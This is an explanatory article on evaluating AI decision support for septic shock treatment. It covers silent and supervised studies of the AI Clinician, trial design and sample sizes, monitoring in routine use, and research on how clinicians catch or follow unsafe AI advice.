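The AI Clinician's developers planned a silent study, XP1, at two NHS trusts in London. An ethics committee gave it a favourable opinion in January 2022 (Health Research Authority, *AI Clinician XP1*). The researchers showed batches of pseudonymised patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the registry entry for the follow-up study.

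According to MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, each of these doctors gave the fluid and vasopressor rates they would choose, saw the AI Clinician's dose, and then gave their rates again. They also rated the software's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The study recorded how often the necessary data were available, how long the system took to respond and how often it froze.

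This is a better design than counting matches. The software has not influenced the first answer, so the change between the two answers measures its influence. The word "certainly" separates doses the doctor considers wrong from those the doctor just would not have chosen. But these answers are still opinions, and a senior doctor may be certain but mistaken about advice that departs from custom.

The study was also very small, with a target of 15 participants. Even if all of them were patients, seeing no dangerous doses would have been compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five patients. The registry entry repeats the team's estimate that the software could cut deaths by 10% in relative terms, which XP1 could not test.

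### Grading what a language model writes

When a language model gives advice in prose, reviewers need an agreed way to grade it before it reaches the ward. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of 21 items in six domains: integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness. The items include whether the answer is specific to the patient, reflects the urgency of the case and states any uncertainty. A panel of 58 people, 36 of them from Taiwan, reviewed the draft, and 42 voted on which items were necessary, with 30 votes needed to keep an item.

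The checklist fits unconventional advice poorly. All 42 voters considered accuracy necessary, and the framework defines it as consistency with established clinical evidence. Another item is whether the answer incorporates guidelines and standard protocols. A recommendation that departs from the guideline would probably lose points on both, even if it were right. The panel dropped items on understanding the mechanism (28 votes) and offering alternatives (27). The steering committee thought these overlapped with others, but a doctor facing a strange recommendation would want both.

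In separate work by the same group, eight clinicians used the framework to score a language model's reports on intensive care cases. Their scores agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.836, where 1 is perfect), so different reviewers can apply the framework consistently, but Yeh's team has not yet linked the scores to patient outcomes. A model that has missed an emergency or invented a fact that affects a dose should not move to the next stage of testing, even if its average score is good.

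### Simulation

Simulation lets doctors use the software before it affects any patient. The AI Clinician's developers planned to run simulations before silent mode, though the order matters little because neither stage changes anyone's care. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes sessions in which 40 doctors of varying seniority were shown the system's suggestions in a realistic simulated unit.

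The main advantage of simulation is that researchers can include dangerous advice on purpose and see whether doctors misread the units, overlook a warning or accept an extreme dose, as some do. They can't learn whether the advice benefits patients, because the simulated patient's responses come from a script or a model. If more than an agreed share of doctors accept a dose known to be dangerous, the developer should change the display and repeat the exercise before bringing the software onto a ward.

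### Supervised use with a few patients: XP2

In the next stage, doctors treating real patients see the advice and remain free to ignore it. The reporting standard for such studies is DECIDE-AI, published in 2022. Vasey's doctoral thesis, *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence* (2023), includes the work on this guideline. Researchers following it should describe who used the software, how it fitted into their work, what errors occurred and whether the developer changed anything during the study. The guideline covers reporting, so a study can comply fully and still have poor results.

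XP2 was to run the AI Clinician in real time on dedicated bedside computers in three intensive care units at Imperial College Healthcare and one at University College London Hospitals. The target was 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. The stated purpose was to test feasibility before a large randomised trial.

Syfrah (2023), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists the questions for each doctor: whether the suggested dose was appropriate, too high or too low, whether the doctor would change the prescription because of it, and whether the doctor would intervene if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. The last question is especially useful for unconventional advice because it separates doses a doctor considers unusual but tolerable, and would neither prescribe nor stop, from doses the doctor thinks are dangerous and would stop.

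A study of this kind can show whether the advice arrives in time to be useful and whether doctors act on it, but it has too few patients and no comparison group to show whether survival improves. It should stop if a patient comes to harm that the advice may have caused, or if the software repeatedly bases its advice on out-of-date readings. If doctors reject nearly all the advice that differs from their own plans, a trial has little point, because patients in both arms would receive almost the same care.

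No results from XP1 or XP2 appear to have been published. MedPath still lists XP1 as recruiting. XP2 was scheduled to run from February to June 2023, but its registry entry has not changed since that February, and Syfrah lists its status as unknown. The research page of Imperial College London's *translational ai in critical care* group describes work on safety assurance but gives no findings from either study. Studies can stall for reasons such as funding or computer systems, so the lack of published results does not mean that the software failed. But eight years after the AI Clinician's publication, the public evidence for it still comes from old records, simulations and interviews.

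Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, interviewed eight doctors and nurses about one real case. From the fourth hour, the AI Clinician had recommended at most about a third of the vasopressor dose the patient received, and nearly twice as much fluid or more, the reverse of its average tendency. One nurse objected to the extra fluid because it might overload the patient. A hospital that has approved the general direction of a system's advice should still expect some individual recommendations to go the other way.

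### Why good early results do not settle the matter

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have been tested first in non-randomised studies and then in randomised trials. The software detects a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and notifies the doctor. Seven of ten non-randomised studies found better outcomes, such as fewer deaths or shorter stays, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*.

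The randomised trials were less favourable. One from 2015 found more dialysis among surgical-ward patients whose doctors received alerts. A 2021 trial in six American hospitals found higher death rates with alerts than with usual care in the non-teaching hospitals. This subgroup result may be due to chance, but an average over all six hospitals would not have shown it, which is a good reason for any trial of treatment advice to report each hospital separately.

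Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more consultations with kidney specialists, more dialysis and less worsening of the kidney injury, but not with lower mortality.

Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces software is especially unreliable. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports lower mortality after the alert began, and gives a rise in the number of patients who stayed in the mildest stage as one possible reason. An alert can lower recorded mortality simply by finding more mild cases. Suppose doctors diagnosed 100 cases a year before the alert, and 30 of those patients died. The alert then finds 50 more cases a year, all mild, and 2 of those patients die. Recorded mortality falls from 30% to 21%, although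 nobody's treatment has changed.

### Trials of what the software recommends

OVISS linked its rule for starting vasopressin with a drop in mortality of about five percentage points. A large trial, the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial (VASSPR), published in *JAMA* in October 2026, has now tested the general idea of starting vasopressin early, in 13 Intermountain Health hospitals in Utah and Idaho. The intervention was a recommendation to use either a lower or a higher threshold for starting the drug, according to MedPath's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. Each hospital switched between the two every month, in a random sequence.

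The trial included 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025. It found no significant difference in survival, time since leaving hospital or other measures of recovery over 28 days, according to *Sepsis*, from the news agency Europa Press. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly, was slightly more common with early treatment. The Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

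VASSPR tested a threshold rather than the OVISS rule itself, but defenders of the rule can no longer cite a general benefit of early vasopressin to argue that the rule's results are plausible.

The AI Clinician's average advice, less fluid and more vasopressor, has fared similarly. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (ARISE FLUIDS Investigators, 2026) compared restricted fluid and early vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors in emergency department patients with septic shock. The trial randomised 1,000 patients, 499 to early vasopressors and 501 to more fluid (ReachMD, 2026). The early-vasopressor group did not have more days alive and out of hospital by day 90. These patients were earlier in their illness than those in intensive care, and everyone in a group followed the same strategy. If the AI Clinician does help, it is probably by tailoring treatment to each patient.

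Neither trial involved AI. The 2025 trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV did randomise patients to automated treatment and found no gain in ventilator-free days. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, describes most of the available evidence on fluid advice as retrospective and "hypothesis-generating".

Two reporting standards apply to randomised trials of AI. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* gives their full names: SPIRIT-AI (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials-AI) and CONSORT-AI (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials-AI). SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which researchers write before the trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the published report. Under both, researchers are expected to state which version of the software the trial uses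 and how staff are supposed to act on its output. A hospital needs these details because a trial of version 2 is only indirect evidence about version 3.

### How many patients a trial needs

A trial needs enough patients to distinguish a real fall in mortality from chance. For two equal groups with death rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula for the number in each is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

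The 1.96 is for the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Suppose mortality is 40% with usual care and 37% when doctors follow the software. The top of the fraction is 7.84 × (0.240 + 0.233), or about 3.71. Dividing by 0.03² gives about 4,100 patients per arm.

That assumes doctors follow the advice. Only advice that differs from the doctor's own plan can change the outcome, and doctors will reject some of it. If they follow half, and the half they follow is no better or worse than the rest, the fall shrinks to 1.5 points. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, to about 16,600 per arm.

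| Comparison | Mortality | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors follow all the advice | 40% and 37% | 4,100 |
| Doctors follow half of the advice that differs from their plan | 40% and 38.5% | 16,600 |
| Trial enrols only patients for whom the advice differs; doctors follow all of it | 40% and 34% | 1,000 |
| Same patients; doctors follow half | 40% and 37% | 4,100 |

The last two rows show how the trial can be smaller if it randomises only patients for whom the software's advice differs from the doctor's plan. They assume that this is half of all patients, so a three-point average fall means a six-point fall among those patients. The doctor enters a plan, and the software compares it with its own advice. If the two differ, the trial randomises the patient to a group whose doctors see the advice or to one whose doctors do not. This design also measures the effect of unconventional advice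 more directly, because it leaves out patients for whom the software would have changed nothing. However, doctors must record a plan each time, which is a nuisance in an emergency.

By the same formula, VASSPR, with about 1,980 patients per group and an assumed mortality of 40%, had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality of about 4.3 percentage points, ignoring the grouping of patients by hospital. The trial would probably have detected a five-point benefit from early vasopressin if doctors had followed the recommendations, but it could easily have missed a benefit of one or two points. Its result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much vasopressin use differed between the two strategies.

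If a trial shows no difference in deaths, either doctors followed the advice and it was no better than their own judgement, or they mostly ignored it. In the second case, the trial doesn't show whether the advice is good, but it does show that buying the software achieves little for the hospital.

### Randomising hospitals and stopping early

Randomising individual patients has a weakness when the treatment is advice. A doctor who sees the software recommend early vasopressin for one patient may start it early for the next, who is in the usual-care group. The groups' treatment becomes more alike and the measured benefit shrinks. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot that has this risk because it randomises individual patients at a single site.

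A cluster trial avoids the problem by randomising whole units or hospitals, but it needs more patients. People treated in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The required number grows by the factor

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per cluster and $\rho$ measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. With 100 patients per unit and a $\rho$ of only 0.01, the factor is 1.99, and 4,100 patients per arm become about 8,200.

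VASSPR reduced this penalty by having each hospital alternate between strategies, as Syfrah (2024) describes. Each hospital then serves as its own comparison, so lasting differences in staffing or patients largely cancel out. Alternating is riskier with software that doctors learn from, because a month of advice may change their habits and so affect the care they give in the usual-care month that follows. Longer periods would help, as would a gap between periods that the analysis leaves out.

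An adaptive trial can change course as results come in, following rules fixed in advance. The simplest rule is to analyse the results halfway through and stop if the answer is already clear. Testing twice raises the risk of a false positive, so the threshold for significance has to be stricter. One common scheme, O'Brien–Fleming, requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point and below about 0.048 at the end.

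The trial can also stop for futility. If deaths are equal in the two groups halfway through, the chance of ending with a significant benefit is about 21%, even if the hoped-for effect is real, and many committees would stop the trial at that point. They should require less evidence to stop a trial because the software appears to increase deaths than to conclude that it reduces them.

Adaptive rules can reduce the number of patients a trial needs by thousands when the effect is large or absent. They help little when the true benefit is 1.5 points, and they do not make doctors follow the advice. They also tempt developers to improve the software partway through the trial. Researchers have to treat an improved version as a new arm, because otherwise the final result combines several versions and does not apply to any single one a hospital could buy.

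A trial could show an average benefit even if patients with complex cases did worse. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one system on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. The system's recommendations improved on the doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. A trial protocol should therefore define complex cases in advance and require their results to be reported separately.

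### Monitoring in routine use

Software that passed a trial can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. One cause is data drift, in which incoming data become less like the data used to build and test the system. This can happen when a laboratory buys a new analyser or a ward starts admitting patients after heart surgery. Changes in treatment can also cause drift. The 2026 sepsis guideline encourages vasopressin for patients on rising doses of norepinephrine, so a system trained on older records has learned from doctors who used vasopressin differently.

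Simple counts will catch some of this. Suppose that during the trial the software recommended a high vasopressor dose for 5% of patients. In a hospital with 400 such patients a month, that would be about 20, and the number would rarely exceed 33 by chance. If it reaches 40 in a month, someone should check the inputs. The hospital can track missing data and response times in the same way.

It should also log every override, which is any time a doctor rejects or changes the advice. A useful entry includes the doctor's own plan, the software's recommendation, the dose the patient received and a short reason. A rising override rate may be the first sign of drift. A very low rate may mean that doctors are accepting good advice or that they have stopped checking it. The reasons are often more informative than the rate. For example, if ten doctors in a month write that their patient was bleeding,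 the software probably cannot detect bleeding.

Outcome comparisons from these logs are much harder to interpret, because doctors choose which advice to follow. An influential example comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which alerts staff to possible sepsis. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* calls this rare prospective evidence that an alert can improve outcomes. But clinicians may respond faster when the ward is well staffed or the signs of sepsis are obvious, and those patients might have done better anyway.

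*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients in a unit whose protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and not before. Of the patients whose care followed the protocol, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the others. After adjustment for severity and other factors, departing from the protocol was still associated with 2.27 times the odds of death (95% interval 1.08 to 4.85).

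Part of the gap arises because the group treated according to the protocol includes many milder cases. A patient who never needed a high dose of norepinephrine and never received vasopressin counts as part of that group. De Nadal warns that confounding may remain and that the study cannot establish cause.

OVISS also found lower mortality when care matched its rule, but that rule starts vasopressin at a median dose of 0.20, which would be premature under de Nadal's protocol. The two rules give conflicting advice for many patients, yet following either one was associated with survival. This may simply be because patients whose illness takes the expected course are more likely both to receive care that matches a rule and to survive.

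Removing the doctor's choice removes this bias. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of software that automatically called the hospital's emergency team. Deaths were lower and the team attended more patients, but this is only an association. The software also gave the team no advice on what to do once it arrived.

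The more reliable solution is to keep some randomisation after the trial ends. A hospital could introduce the software to its units in random order, or withhold the advice from a random tenth of patients while its benefit remains uncertain. Intermountain Health is already using the infrastructure from VASSPR for further trials within routine care. The hospital also needs its own rule for switching the software off, whatever the manufacturer must report by law. The software should be switched off at once if it bases doses on wrong data, or if mortality is higher among patients randomised to the advice, even if the earlier trial was favourable.

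## How well clinicians catch bad advice

Override logs and continued randomisation can take months to reveal a problem, and until then the hospital relies on its doctors to reject each piece of bad advice. The most realistic test of whether doctors do this is a simulation study by Festor and colleagues in which 38 intensive care doctors set doses for six patients before seeing any AI advice.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

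The same mannequin represented all six patients. The room had a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a bedside nurse played by a researcher. The doctors chose doses and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed the AI's doses, and the doctors answered the same questions again. Finally, the researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

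The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using an AI system, so that they could control what each doctor saw. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 228 trials, 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively. The doctors were under no time pressure.

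The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). The study's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts cases where the doctor asked for senior help without stopping the dose. The researchers assume that the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice. That is reasonable if a senior doctor is free, but at night the patient may receive the dose before one arrives.

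The 29% is surprisingly high because the researchers had explained that a doctor could disagree with a dose without considering it dangerous enough to stop. Some of the "safe" advice evidently looked less safe to the doctors than to the people who wrote it.

Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 83%, a difference that chance could explain. (One of these figures must be slightly off, since the two groups together stopped 83%.) Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. Counting those requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. Hospitals that let junior doctors use such a system should make sure they have someone to ask for a second opinion.

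In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors (5%), both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose. With so few doctors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%.

A doctor can refuse a recommended dose and still be influenced by it. The doctors changed their own prescriptions in 46% of the trials after seeing the advice. They shifted the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. The larger shift is about a third of the norepinephrine dose at which the older guidelines suggested adding vasopressin. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have caught some of these changes.

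### Most refusals would concern safe advice

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, but a system fit for a ward would be wrong much less often. Suppose 5% of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and doctors respond at the rates in the study.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 41.5 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Safe advice | 275.5 | 674.5 | 950 |
| All advice | 317 | 683 | 1,000 |

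Doctors accept 8 or 9 unsafe recommendations and refuse about 275 safe ones. Only 13% of the refusals (41.5 of 317) concern unsafe advice. If 1% of the advice were unsafe, that share would be less than 3%.

The doctors' check is still worth having, because it lowers the unsafe share of the advice that reaches patients from 5% to about 1.2%. Refusing 275 of the safe doses does no harm if those doses were no better than the doctors' own. But if they were the improvements the hospital bought the software for, patients lose more than a quarter of the benefit.

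The example also shows that the override rate is a poor way to detect an increase in unsafe advice. If the share of unsafe advice doubled to 10%, doctors would refuse about 34% of all recommendations instead of 32%, a change that a hospital could easily miss. Doctors may also catch a smaller share of unsafe advice when it is rare, because they stop expecting it, but the simulation could not test this.

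### Extreme doses are the easy case

The unsafe doses in this study were extreme, so it may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that doctors reject extreme doses, but not that they can tell whether a departure from usual care is harmful or beneficial, which is the same problem as in the mysterious oracle dilemma.

A doctor who refused any dose far from what they would have given, without thinking further about the patient, would stop most of the extreme doses and some of the moderate ones, much as the 38 doctors did.

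The eye-tracking results are compatible with this explanation. Doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more than they did after safe advice. They had just examined the patient, though, so they may not have needed to look again.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by including unusual advice known to be good, but nobody has a list of such doses for sepsis. Diagnosis is easier to study because researchers can know the right answer.

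### Automation bias and undue distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor affected by it follows wrong advice and makes a mistake they would have avoided on their own. The opposite error is undue distrust, in which the doctor rejects good advice and keeps to a worse plan.

Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. These doctors did far worse than those in the sepsis simulation, probably in part because a wrong mammogram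 reading can look plausible, unlike an absurd dose. Clinicians may therefore follow harmful treatment advice that looks plausible more often than the simulation suggests.

Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional access to ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% consulted, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score is an average over all six cases,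 so if the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about 28 points. The trial used an older model, GPT-4o, but this matters little because the researchers wrote the errors.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians often failed to notice when an AI assistant's advice was harmful.

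In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) used an invented disease and drug to test whether physicians learn from experience when to distrust an AI system. Each of 60 patients had an AI label of either high or low sensitivity to the drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to treat and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered whichever label they had.

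The 105 physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. In another experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. They had no other information about the patients, and relying on the label may have seemed sensible when the disease was unfamiliar. But real outcomes in intensive care are harder to interpret, because they arrive late and depend on many treatments, so doctors are unlikely to discover from their own patients that an unusual dose doesn't work.

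Rejecting good advice gets less attention than accepting bad advice, but it can do more harm when the software is accurate. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, an October 2026 study, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were wrong in 16 of the 395 where they then accepted its diagnosis and in 71 of the 104 where they rejected it. The AI may also have been wrong in some of those 71, but most of the rejections did not help. Otology professors rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than junior doctors did, and even they were right in only 42% of the cases where they did so.

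Some doctors ignore advice altogether. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on decision support for emergencies, twelve participants ignored the AI's recommendations. One surgical resident worried about the opposite, that a trainee might be afraid to contradict a system whose accuracy they did not know. More experienced doctors seem less prone to both errors. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found that automation bias and harmful distrust were both strongest among medical students and weakest among doctors with at least 11 years of experience.

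### Explanations do not reliably help

Two earlier experiments by the AI Clinician's developers gave little support to the idea that explanations help doctors catch bad advice. Developers often propose explanations because they expect a doctor who can see the reasons for a dose to notice when those reasons are bad.

In a 2023 study by Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 written cases. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with an explanation listing the measurements that had most influenced it. Compared with no advice, the AI's dose alone shifted fluid prescriptions by 90 millilitres an hour, and the dose with an explanation shifted them by 85. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute either way, so the explanation did not make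 the advice more influential. The study included no deliberately unsafe doses, so it did not test whether explanations help doctors to catch errors.

Prescriptions also became more varied from doctor to doctor when the suggested dose was higher than they would otherwise have given, and less varied when it was lower. If a hospital uses software to standardise treatment, advice to give more of a drug may therefore have the opposite effect.

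The second experiment did include unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 19 doctors from the simulated ward whose gaze was successfully recorded. The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most influential measurements, and three influential examples from the training data. The explanations drew an average of 94 glances when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. This difference is not clear evidence that doctors paid more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but the sample was too small to rule that out.

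The doctors rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. The 2023 study also found no link between how useful doctors thought the explanations were and whether they followed the advice. A developer who reports that doctors liked the explanations has therefore not shown that the explanations improve decisions.

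More recent work on other tasks is no more encouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, people read X-rays with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that influenced the software. Their accuracy generally fell when they saw the heatmap and rose again when they also saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

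These explanations describe how the software reached its output. For example, a list with lactate and blood pressure at the top shows the doctor which measurements most influenced that output. But an unconventional dose needs support that the list doesn't provide, such as how many similar patients received the dose and what happened to them.

### Workload and loss of skill

The simulation gave doctors as long as they wanted, which is rare on a real ward. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that time pressure made participants rely more on the AI's output and appeared to worsen the harm from wrong output. Checking an unusual dose takes time, so a busy doctor may accept or dismiss it without checking.

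Busy doctors may also stop using the software. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of a decision support system in an emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks. Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. If doctors have to open the software to see its advice, they may therefore miss it when they are most tired. If the software interrupts them, they will see the advice but may have no time to judge it.

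Over time, doctors who rely on software may lose the skill they need to judge it. There is little direct evidence of this. *Augmentation or erosion* identifies one study that measured the effect, a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. A change in patients or workload between the two periods could explain some of the fall. No comparable study of vasopressor dosing seems to exist. But doctors recognise an odd dose by comparing it with the one they would have chosen, so those who seldom choose doses will probably become worse at recognising odd ones.

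### Recording the doctor's plan first

A hospital can ask doctors to enter their own plan before the software shows its advice. This keeps them in practice and gives them something to compare the advice with.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested whether it matters when physicians consult a language model. Some of the 70 American physicians consulted the model from the start of each diagnostic case, while others wrote down their own assessment first and revised it after seeing the model's output. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Both did better than the 75% that physicians scored before seeing any AI output. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

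This counts against recording the plan first, but the model alone scored 87% in this trial, so anything that moved physicians toward its answers was likely to raise their scores. An independent plan is more useful when the advice is unproven, as it is for every system that recommends vasopressor doses. Writing a plan first also does not seem to stop doctors from changing their minds. After seeing the model's opinion, physicians who had written their own assessment improved their scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

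In the trial, the language model's answers seemed to follow what the physician had written, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's assessment. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a clinician's input can make a model's advice better or worse. A doctor may then take the model's agreement as a second opinion when it partly repeats their own. The hospital can avoid this by withholding the doctor's plan from the software until it has produced its advice.

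### Showing uncertainty

When software presents every dose with equal confidence, doctors can't tell from its output which ones to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial of a possible remedy. Seventy-two physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

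This is the best evidence here for any design remedy, but it may not apply to unconventional treatment. The rating for each case was the average of ratings from three other language models. Such models have learned from much the same medical literature, so they would probably give a red light to a dose that departs from guidelines, whether the change was harmful or an improvement.

Vague warnings are less useful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. A warning that appears on all advice increases undue distrust, so warnings have to distinguish good advice from bad.

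Clinicians' preferences depend on why the system is uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI prescribing, described two cases. In one, the outcome was inherently hard to predict, and 71% of clinicians preferred a summary of the competing options while 15% preferred no recommendation. In the other, the system lacked the relevant knowledge, and 37% preferred the summary while 47% preferred no recommendation. When the system recommends a treatment that few similar patients have received, it also lacks relevant knowledge, so there is a good argument for withholding the advice. These are only preferences, though, and clinicians' opinions of explanations have been a poor guide to what they use.

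### Offering several options

If two or three treatments have nearly equal estimated value, showing only the top one makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Showing them all seems more honest and might make doctors think harder. Sivaraman and colleagues tested this with 228 American critical care physicians and real recommendations from their sepsis model, the one that had done worse in complex cases. They chose six complex cases, and five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for each. The table shows how often physicians picked a treatment with the highest rating.

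| What the physician saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Advice given as a single recommendation, several options or a list of options to avoid did not differ significantly from no advice. The single recommendation did significantly better than the list of options to avoid, and several options did no better than one. Some physicians found it frustrating to see conflicting options with similar confidence.

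Doctors can be more likely to change a plan when they see several alternatives instead of one. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) gave 402 primary care physicians two cases, each with an existing plan and either one alternative or several. They switched to an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one and 62% when they saw two or more. Going beyond two made no further difference. All the alternatives were reasonable by design, so the trial doesn't show that seeing several leads to better choices. If the alternatives come from a model that is wrong about the patient, showing several could do harm by persuading more doctors to switch.

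The physicians in Sivaraman's experiment did much better than the single recommendation they received, mainly because many of them adapted it. They chose exactly the recommended treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% without advice, and were about as likely to do so when the advice was poor. When it was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the suggested fluid plan with a different decision about vasopressors. These treatments were top-rated much more often than those further from the recommendation. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so it needs confirmation.

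The display also misled physicians about the evidence. It described the recommendation as based on the outcomes of 100 similar patients, but the model had divided those patients among twelve possible treatments, so the death rate for an unusual treatment could come from just a few people. Showing the number of patients who received the recommended treatment would have been more useful.

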